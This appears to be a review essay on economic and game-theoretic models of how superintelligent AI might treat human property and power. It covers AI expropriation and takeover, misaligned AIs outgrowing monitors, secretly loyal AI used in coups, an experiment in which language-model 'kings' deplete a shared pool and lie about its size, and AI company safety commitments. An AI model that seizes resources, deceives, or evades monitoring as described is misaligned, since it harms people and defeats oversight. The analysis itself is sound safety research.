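The AI can now take the little they have, leave them alone, or pay them in advance for zinc they will mine later. Suppose the zinc would be worth 6 to the AI on delivery, while leaving people alone and working on something else is worth 3. If β is the discount factor for the delay, the AI pays in advance when 6β ≥ 3, which means β is at least 1/2. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence level.

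Thompson takes the idea from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Bandits could not steal goods that nobody had yet produced, so traders could make them pay first. This avoids the enforcement problem in *Efficient Plunder*, because the stronger party has to carry out its side of the deal first.

But the weaker party must then keep its own promise. Thompson argues that it would, because the AI could otherwise seize what people have. His payoffs, however, leave out the effort of mining. Apart from the seizure, people gain just as much from the advance whether or not they deliver the zinc. If mining is hard, people who own almost nothing may prefer to keep the advance and let the AI seize the little they have. The AI would foresee this and refuse to pay in advance.

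The AI could also force people to work. Thompson relies on the owner's long-term interest to limit the cruelty of slavery, but an AI with only one chance to take something has no such interest. When payment in advance works, people receive their highest payoff, as they do under an effective government. In Thompson's model, this is better for them than a patient monopolist's tax, although he describes the cases as progressively worse for humanity.

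He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. His model supports this conclusion as long as the AI wants something that people will go on producing, but an AI that could replace human workers might not want any such thing.

### When the AI can do the work itself

If the monopolist AI could run the mines itself after seizing them, its income after the robbery, s, would be higher. With S = 10 and T = 6 as before, an s of 2 means that the AI taxes people if δ is at least 0.5. If s is 5, δ must be at least 0.8. If s is 6 or more, no amount of patience is enough, because the AI earns at least as much in every later period as it would from the tax. Above 6, patience makes seizure more attractive, because a patient AI gives more weight to the extra income it would get from people's land and machines year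 after year. This extends Thompson's model, which assumes that s is always lower than T.

Thompson defends the assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at mining, its computing power might be worth more in interstellar engineering. It could then leave the mining to people, whose time has fewer valuable uses. This is a good reason for the AI to want human labour, but it doesn't determine how much land, energy and food the AI would leave to the labourers. The economics writer Noah Smith expects well-paid human jobs to survive for the same reason, but he allows that starving people to build more AI could be profitable if energy can be turned into more computing power.

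Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to reduce any harm it did as a by-product, such as pollution. But an AI could have no use for people's work and still want their land and metal. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) allows for this by treating the AI's dependence on people separately from its desire for resources.

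In this model, people get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest. If people have enough to sustain their labour and institutions, the AI produces κ for each unit it holds, where κ is its capability. Otherwise, it produces only θκ. The number θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without people to 1 if it does not need them. Mohseni asks under what conditions people would be at least as well off as before AI, when they held all the resources but used them less productively.

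Suppose the AI does not care about people. Without their help it would hold everything and produce θκ. If it leaves them a share x and they cooperate, it produces κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from cooperation only if

x < 1 − θ.

The AI's capability cancels out of this condition because a more capable AI produces proportionately more both with and without human help. The human share falls as the AI becomes less dependent on that help. The table shows the upper limit on what people could get, calculated from Mohseni's formula. It uses a version of the model in which AI makes each unit of resources three times as productive in human hands, so people need a third of the resources to be as well off as before.

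| AI's independence (θ) | Most the AI would give up | Human welfare at that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

People may get much less than this limit even while the AI still needs them. In a bargain, each side can be sure only of what it would have if talks broke down, and for people this may be less than they had before AI. Suppose they would then lose half of their former welfare, because the AI would outbid them for land and energy or take these by force. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them about 0.32, and they would accept. In an example where the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all grow, exchange no longer keeps people at their former level once the AI's independence reaches about 0.34, well before it reaches 0.67.

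People have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails. This threat resembles the government sanctions in Thompson's model. Mohseni measures the damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce, so the same amount of damage is a smaller threat as the AI becomes more capable. When the AI is fully independent, people must be able to threaten damage greater than the share they need. Otherwise, the AI would rather accept the damage than leave them that share.

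Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameters. In 62.3% of them, some division would have left both people and the AI better off than having no relationship. Bargaining with an AI that did not care about people gave them enough to be better off in only 36.8% of the combinations. The gap comes from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they don't estimate how likely each outcome is.

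The model assumes that an AI's independence from people grows with its capability. If new tasks that need people keep appearing, the AI may always depend on them, and exchange could continue to protect them. Mohseni also concedes that an AI might be able to get everything it wants without touching what people have, in which case they would lose nothing in a breakdown. The results are worst for people if the AI's goals are insatiable, so that it always has a more valuable use for another unit of resources than they do. In that case, only an AI that cared almost exclusively about people would leave them enough.

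Thompson and Mohseni disagree partly because they use different standards. Thompson asks whether the AI would take everything, while Mohseni asks whether people would be as well off as before. A heavily taxed population could meet Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's. They also disagree about what happens when human work stops being useful, and here the history of working animals supports Mohseni's view. Owners in the United States had every reason to look after their horses and mules while the animals pulled ploughs, but the number of horses and mules fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

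### A prisoner's dilemma and legal rights

An AI may also attack because it fears that people will attack first. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), treat this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. In this illustration, the payoff to people comes first.

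| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking too and 0 otherwise. The AI has the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. An AI has no use for payment if it can't own anything, and little reason to expect payment if it can't enforce a contract. With both rights, AIs and people could trade repeatedly, and an attack would end that trade.

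Suppose trade raises the payoff from peace to 4 per period, and an attack brings 5 once and then 1 per period as the fighting continues. Peace is then worth at least as much as attacking to anyone with a discount factor of at least 0.25. In the repeated game without trade, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.5. Trade makes peace easier to sustain because both sides would lose the gains from trade if they fought.

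But if the AI can win outright, it might get 4.5 per period from what it seizes. That is more than it gets from trade, so it would attack however patient it was. As Mohseni notes, Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which they say "may simply not need anything from humans". So their proposal is meant for the period when people and AIs can still hurt and help each other. It may do a lot of good, but it gives no reason to expect the rights to last beyond that period.

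Courts could in principle keep protecting people who have lost their leverage, but only if something could enforce the judgments against an AI able to ignore any human police force. Mohseni argues that the enforcer would have to be either another AI, whose attitude to people would then matter, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

### Would each AI fear being next?

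If several AIs own property, they may want to keep property rights secure for their own sake. Assadi argues that AIs would respect human property because each would fear that its own property would be taken next once expropriation became normal. In this argument, the AIs themselves enforce property rights, and they need not care about people to do so.

The argument resembles the account of mutual fear among rulers in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's coalition model, but people are much less protected in that model. Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5, like the rulers who were safe from one another, and humanity has a combined power of 0.5. The AIs would be just as safe from one another after removing humanity, so they would take everything people own.

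Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin's bargaining model leads to a similar result. Strong AIs that could each block an attack on themselves would be like the model's two agents with vetoes, who can safely rob a third agent.

The allocation (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in Jordan's games fits Assadi's argument better. Agent 3 keeps its quarter because agent 2 fears what agent 1 would do with the added wealth. Human property might likewise be large enough to upset a balance between AIs. But this protection disappears if agents 1 and 2 have an equal advantage, even a slight one, that does not come from wealth, and AIs would probably have a large one.

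Assadi's argument therefore depends on the AIs believing that robbing people would change how they treat one another. This is a belief about precedent, like the one that could lead Myerson's courtiers to defend a constitution, and it could be a norm in the full sense. It could protect people only if there are several AIs, none of them is decisive, and they cannot agree on a rule that excludes only humans from protection. The second condition is necessary because a decisive AI would have nobody to fear.

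The last condition is the hardest to meet, because humans and AIs are easy to tell apart. The rule "property is safe if its owner is an AI" is about as simple as "property is safe", and it gives AIs the same security while letting them take what people own. Human societies have often protected insiders' property while taking land from outsiders.

The line would be harder to draw if people and AIs jointly owned companies, because taking the human share would also disrupt the property of AIs. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it might also not want to set a precedent for the strong to take from the obsolete. It could still prefer a rule that protected outdated AIs but not people, though it would have to trust its successors to make the same distinction. These possibilities are speculative, but they suggest that how ownership is arranged matters more to Assadi's argument than the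 number of AIs.

Another complication is that copies of one AI, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, as Mohseni points out. AIs that trusted their own copies completely could act as one decisive agent, however many there were.

### Competition among AIs

Even if a norm of respecting human property took hold among AIs, it would be costly to follow. An AI that leaves resources to people has fewer to use for its own growth. Mohseni models a population in which AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned AIs leave people a share xₐ, and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q and take a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned AIs spread if

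σq < xₐ.

If aligned AIs leave people 20% and the monitors catch half of the misaligned ones, a penalty of 30% is too small, because the expected loss of 15% is less than the 20% that misaligned AIs save. A penalty of 50% raises the expected loss to 25% and keeps misaligned AIs rare. But if the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned AIs become more common. In this example, they take over once they exceed a fifth of the population. The norm would therefore need reliable punishment from the start, and the AIs would have to keep providing it after people no longer could.

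Competition between AIs can also help people. In Thompson's model, several AIs bidding for the cooperation of the human population can raise the human share as high as 1 − θ. But they will not bid more than this cooperation is worth to them, so the limit falls to zero as the AIs become independent of people. If an AI can buy the same input from several identical human groups, the groups undercut each other until each receives no more than it would without a deal. Leverage then belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as a small human group in charge of the supply of chips.

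Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach an even starker conclusion about trade. In their model, a fixed amount of money circulates among agents, and each agent decides how to divide its spending between its own products and those of others. Agents care about their long-run benefit per period, so they must consider whether the money they spend will come back to them.

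Suppose there are two agents, A and B, and B spends all its money on A's products. Agent A gets a benefit of a for each dollar it spends on itself and b for each dollar it spends on B. If A buys only from itself, it ends up with all the money, and its benefit per period is a. If A buys only from B, the money divides equally between them and A's benefit is b/2. Buying from B is worthwhile only if b is at least 2a. This is the best case for trade, since B returns everything it earns. Cai and colleagues prove that trade between two agents can occur in equilibrium only if it at least doubles the benefit per dollar for both. Even then, an equilibrium without trade also exists, because neither agent wants to spend money it won't get back.

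In a version with two powerful AIs and two people, every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either person, so the AIs buy only from AIs. People would like to buy from the AIs too, but the AIs would never spend that money on what people sell, so people buy only from one another. AIs and people do not trade with each other in any equilibrium.

This result contradicts Smith and Thompson on comparative advantage, largely because of how Cai and colleagues set up the model. The benefit per dollar is fixed, so people cannot win customers by lowering their prices. Each agent's spending pattern is fixed too. In an ordinary market, a person who could not find work at one wage could accept a lower one, and an AI with better uses for its time might then hire them. The result is best read as a warning about an economy in which human wages cannot fall far enough, or in which people could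 not live on the wages that AIs would pay.

The model also contains no theft. When AIs stop trading with people, people keep their own economy and trade among themselves. That separation would be peaceful only if the AIs had no use for human land and energy. Otherwise, an AI that bought nothing from people would lose no future income by robbing them, so the restraint Thompson describes would be gone.

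### Language models as kings

All these results come from equations about idealised agents. Researchers have also put existing language models in positions of unequal power and recorded how the models behaved.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah 2026) adapts a laboratory experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. Four copies of the same language model share a pool of $120. The game lasts up to twelve rounds, and each copy can take up to $30 per round. Whatever remains doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. A copy's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left in the pool.

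Borah compared four versions of the rules. In the first, all four agents are equal and choose at the same time. In the second, a "boss" has the same $30 limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" also chooses last but may take everything that remains. In the fourth, only the king knows how large the pool is, and it can lie to the others about it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds, with five runs for each model and version.

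| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged across the eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. For the six models in the table, the king misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds.

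A selfish but patient king has good reason to leave some of the money. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, the remaining $60 doubles to $120. The king earns 5 from what it took and 15 from what it left, which comes to 20 per round and 240 over the game. If it takes all $75 in the first round, it earns 25 and the game ends. The king is a small-scale version of Thompson's monopolist, whose future income depends on what it leaves behind.

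Most of the models did not act as Thompson's theory predicts. GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of $72.60 in the first round, and all of its games with a king collapsed after one round. The four agents together earned about 42, compared with 953 in GPT-4o's games. Yet GPT-4o-mini answered all 50 questions correctly in a separate test of whether it could work out a sustainable amount to take. Its kings took too much to serve their own interests. A superintelligence would presumably not make this mistake, so the collapses are weak evidence about what it would do with the same power.

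The more successful kings behaved much as the theory predicts. In the runs that Borah shows in detail, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little until the last round, when no future income depended on their restraint, and then took a large share.

Borah repeated the king version with neutral labels for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, in case words like "king" and "peasant" had prompted the models to act out a familiar story, and found practically no difference. GPT-4o-mini's pools still collapsed almost at once, and GPT-4o's still lasted. In the original experiment, 19 human kings took an average of $18.16, close to the $17.40 that GPT-4o's kings took in their first round. But the people played only once, so they had less reason to hold back than the models, which had later rounds to protect.

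### A legal norm in the prompt

An experimenter can add a norm to such a simulation just by writing it into the prompt. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight language models play out the dispute over Greenland, with roles for the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions. The models completed 3,604 games, for a total of 108,120 recorded actions.

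Adl and Williams studied why an alliance might be unable to restrain its strongest member. In their theory, each ally wants the rule against coercion to survive but would prefer others to defend it. Suppose that defending the rule is worth 3 to each ally who takes part, that those who take part split losses totaling 6 equally, and that staying quiet is worth 1. An ally acting with one other would get 3 − 3 = 0 and would stay quiet. An ally acting with three others would get 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and would join. The allies could therefore all defend the rule or all stay quiet, depending on what each expects of the others. A norm can coordinate dispersed force in this way, but it fails if the strongest member can defeat all the others together.

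All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Escalation fell sharply, almost to its original level, when prompts in English instead stressed Greenland's right to self-determination and the rules of international law that no treaty may override. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of games, and only three of the eight models achieved this.

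The drop in escalation shows that an explicit legal norm can change how these models answer, but not that the norm would bind a player with something to gain by breaking it. The models held no territory and lost nothing when an alliance broke down, and they had learned from human writing in which governments are often expected to respect the law. Changing the prompt's wording was enough to make the same models more or less aggressive. If a superintelligence restrained itself only because of its instructions, its restraint would depend on its training and on whoever wrote the instructions, neither of which gives weaker agents a constraint they could enforce.

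## Small human groups that command advanced AI, 2025 and 2026

The people who train an AI system and write its instructions could use it to take power. In the past, anyone who tried to seize power needed many soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to produce the wealth that paid for both. If enough of them refused, the ruler would fall. If AI could do their work, a ruler would no longer need their agreement.

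In this argument, the danger comes from an AI that obeys, whereas Thompson and Mohseni were concerned with one that pursues its own goals.

### Taking power without supporters

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The people in charge of an AI project could make its systems secretly loyal to them. A military robot could then pass its security tests and later help them seize power. A few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, weapons research or hacking.

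The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Leaders have to persuade a workforce of that size that what they are doing is at least acceptable.

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but 80,000 Hours points out that elsewhere a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. A group with AI might therefore need only a small automated force. It could get one if the military had trained its systems to obey a particular official instead of the law, if the systems had a hidden loyalty, or if the group could hack many of them at once. This would require armies to deploy autonomous weapons widely and their tests to miss the problem. Careful armies might avoid both mistakes, though competition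 between countries could rush them.

A group could also gain power more slowly, by becoming rich. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue, this reason would weaken even if elections continued, and people whose work nobody needed could achieve little by striking.

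80,000 Hours adds that powerful people could make it harder for everyone else to understand what was happening, either by keeping their best systems secret or by giving the public AI advisers that subtly favour the company that built them. An absolute leader in Myerson's model relies on similar ignorance among the captains.

80,000 Hours calls the economic routes quite speculative and notes that controlling one government would fall well short of controlling the world. To control the world, a small group would also have to stay ahead of its foreign rivals.

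### When a lead becomes permanent

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and asks when the follower could no longer catch up. The leader has a *decisive economic advantage* if the ordinary workings of the economy widen its lead faster than the follower can close it.

Let x be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, and z its advantage in how widely its economy uses AI. Both are zero when the blocs are level. In the simplest version, once the initial head start has faded, they change each year by

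change in x = βz − ax,

change in z = ρx − bz.

The numbers a and b measure how quickly the two advantages fade as rivals copy and catch up. The number β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much better AI speeds up its adoption. The lead keeps growing if

βρ > ab.

If x were fixed, the advantage in use, z, would settle at ρx/b and add βρx/b to the quality advantage each year. Copying removes ax, so the lead grows if βρx/b is larger than ax.

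In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are both 0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. Even a small lead grows because βρ (0.81) is greater than ab (0.04). In another example, a and b are both 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The follower catches up because βρ (0.005) is less than ab (0.0625).

A lead can also become permanent in two other ways. In an *intelligence explosion*, AI speeds up AI research so much that the quality advantage reinforces itself, which makes *a* negative. Alternatively, if a shortage of chips and data centres limits how much AI a bloc can use, the leader can spend its higher income on building more of them, so the shortage holds the follower back more.

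Sytsma simulated the model with thousands of parameter combinations. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. The leader was at least a hundred times richer within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. Of those runs, 96% included an intelligence explosion.

These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the parameter for self-reinforcing research uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, and every positive value counts as an intelligence explosion, so about five-eighths of the runs had one by assumption. Someone who expects AI research to get harder faster than AI can speed it up would choose a different range and find far fewer extreme gaps.

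The results about timing are more useful. When the follower waited until the leader was five times richer before slowing its research and limiting its hardware, a medium-strength package of these measures prevented the hundredfold gap in 67.5% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2% with one. Once the gap is a hundredfold, a leader that invests a tenth of its income in hardware spends as much on it each year as the follower produces in ten years.

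Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the power to coerce anyone. A much poorer country might still deter an attack, for example with nuclear weapons. The model also treats each bloc as a unit, so it does not address who controls the leading bloc. A small group would also have to win control of that bloc.

### A coalition that shrinks to one agent

None of these works uses pillage games or the theory of ruling coalitions, so applying those models here is an inference.

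In the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, mutual fear restrains only agents who need partners, and AI could increase a leader's power without adding a member to the coalition. In the earlier example, a leader with power 10 lost everything to three rivals, while one with power 13 took everything. If AI supplied the missing 3 units, the leader would have no partners and so nobody inside the coalition to fear. In Jordan's games, AI that strengthened its owner regardless of wealth would have the same effect once the owner became decisive.

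The same example suggests that the leader is in danger before this point. People who saw a leader's AI workforce growing towards half of all power would have good reason to remove the leader early, as the three rivals did at 10 units. The leader would want to hide the growth or get through this period before anybody could respond.

AI systems secretly loyal to a leader would help hide an attempt to seize power, and an intelligence explosion would leave others less time to respond. Both would undermine the coalition model's assumptions that agents know one another's strength and that power stays fixed while they decide what to do. Mutual fear may therefore protect people much less well against a leader who commands advanced AI than against a general who has to recruit one regiment at a time.

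The inference also treats AI as equipment, but an AI with its own goals would be another agent, possibly the strongest one. A commenter on the post about AI-enabled coups argued that a group attempting a coup would have to trust its AI to seize power, and could not easily use people to control the AI while it did so. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. 80,000 Hours thinks fear of this might discourage some people from attempting a coup. It would not discourage someone who wrongly believed that the AI was loyal.

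An AI that does not seek power could also refuse orders. 80,000 Hours suggests training AI systems to follow the law and auditing them for hidden loyalties. An automated soldier that refused illegal orders would restore the check that human soldiers once provided. But this would restrain a leader only if somebody else could stop the leader from retraining the soldier.

### What could keep power dispersed

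Each claim in the argument for concentration needs its own assumptions, so evidence against one does not necessarily refute the others.

| Claim | What it assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A small group can seize a state without human support | AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, and obeys the group | Staff who can still refuse, or AI that refuses illegal orders |
| One developer can leave its rivals behind | AI speeds up research faster than rivals can copy the results | Rivals that stay close behind as AI takes over more of the research |
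| A bloc can stay ahead without an intelligence explosion | Its income buys hardware and experience that rivals cannot match | Shared control of computing power, or little learning from use |
| The public loses its economic leverage | Governments no longer need people's work or taxes | Important jobs that continue to need people |

There are good reasons to expect power to stay dispersed. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. AI research may not reinforce itself strongly. If AI comes to depend less on expensive training and more on computing power during use, more companies may be able to compete at the frontier. Voters, courts, the media and existing elites will also try to keep the power they have.

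A simple calculation shows how competition, open models and states could each help. Suppose a group's power equals its computing power multiplied by the quality of its AI. Let c be the group's share of the world's computing power, and suppose its AI is q times as good as everyone else's. The group is stronger than all the others together if

qc > 1 − c.

With 40% of the computing power, its AI would have to be more than 1.5 times as good, and with 10%, more than nine times as good. Competition keeps q close to 1, and so do open models, which anyone can download and run, if they are nearly as good as the best private ones. States can limit c by preventing any one group from controlling too many data centres, and 80,000 Hours suggests building them in several democracies.

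This calculation is only an illustration, and it assumes that the others would act together. It also shows a limit of open models, since somebody without computing power gains little from a free copy. Open models would also spread any dangerous capabilities, and 80,000 Hours concedes that concentrating power could make it easier to prevent the misuse of biological weapons.

Rivals provide less protection the faster AI improves. A competitor six months behind is a serious check on the leader when six months make little difference, but during an intelligence explosion the leader might be able to act decisively before the competitor caught up. Those who expect dispersal therefore have a strong case if progress is gradual, but they also need to argue that progress won't be very fast.

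### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer that holds back on its own may lose its place to a less careful one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its safety policy in February 2026 partly for this reason.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the safety measures that increasingly capable models would require. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text implied that the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also say the old policy contained a commitment to pause.

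Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic says that this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations, which it will not promise to follow alone. It has also made some commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the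 same.

Whether a conditional promise to pause can hold depends on what a developer gains by breaking it. Suppose two developers get 4 each if both pause and 2 each if neither does. If only one pauses, it gets 0. If the other gets 3 in that case, each prefers to pause as long as it expects the other to pause. If the other gets 5, each would rather break the promise, so a penalty is needed to make it hold. The benefits of being first in AI could be large enough to make the second case realistic.

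A promise to pause only when ahead is also weak because it applies when rivals are furthest behind, and so least able to punish the leader for breaking it.

The old commitment led some people to believe that Anthropic had bound itself. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy if others did not adopt similar commitments, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had said the policy was binding.

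The visible penalty for the change was a loss of trust. The blogger TheZvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic could lose employees or customers as a result, but nobody had the authority to make it keep the old policy.

Anthropic has since strengthened some of its internal checks. According to Anthropic (2026), the company expanded the channels through which employees can report breaches. In April it also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Like Myerson's courts, these checks help people inside an organisation find out whether its leaders have cheated. But they test whether the company follows its current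 policy, which it can change.

Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate most research, all developers should have controls that even a chief executive could not get around. These would address the risk of a few insiders using the best systems for themselves. Anthropic's own plan is to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. It does not promise to adopt the stricter controls on executives alone.

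None of this confirms a model of coalition formation. Anthropic's explanation is consistent with the two-developer example, but a company that just wanted more freedom could have given the same one. The models' capabilities were also hard to measure. In February, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like.

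### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The signatories agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding".

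The controls are meant to catch models that hack computer systems, gain unauthorized access, or create biological or chemical dangers. They would do less to stop an executive who used an obedient model to gain power.

The companies and the government have since agreed on dates. After a meeting on 3 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies would form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They committed to setting minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aimed to have the board committees meet by then. At the time of the meeting, it was too early to tell whether the companies would comply.

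If a company broke the accord, its board committee could demand changes and an auditor could report the problem, but the committee is part of the company and the company hires the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may carry them out. The other signatories could retaliate by dropping their own safeguards, but this would harm the public as well as the offender.

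The government has more effective ways to punish a company outside the accord. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it might be accused of deception. A federal task force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. Crowell & Moring says the task force must report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, which is about the start of February 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. The companies may therefore keep their promises partly to avoid stricter rules.

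These threats work because the companies still depend on customers, staff, electricity and courts that a government can influence. But stronger government control could help officials who wanted to use the companies' AI to seize power themselves. 80,000 Hours warns of this risk and suggests giving several trusted bodies, including Congress and independent auditors, access to the most capable systems when releasing them widely would be unsafe.
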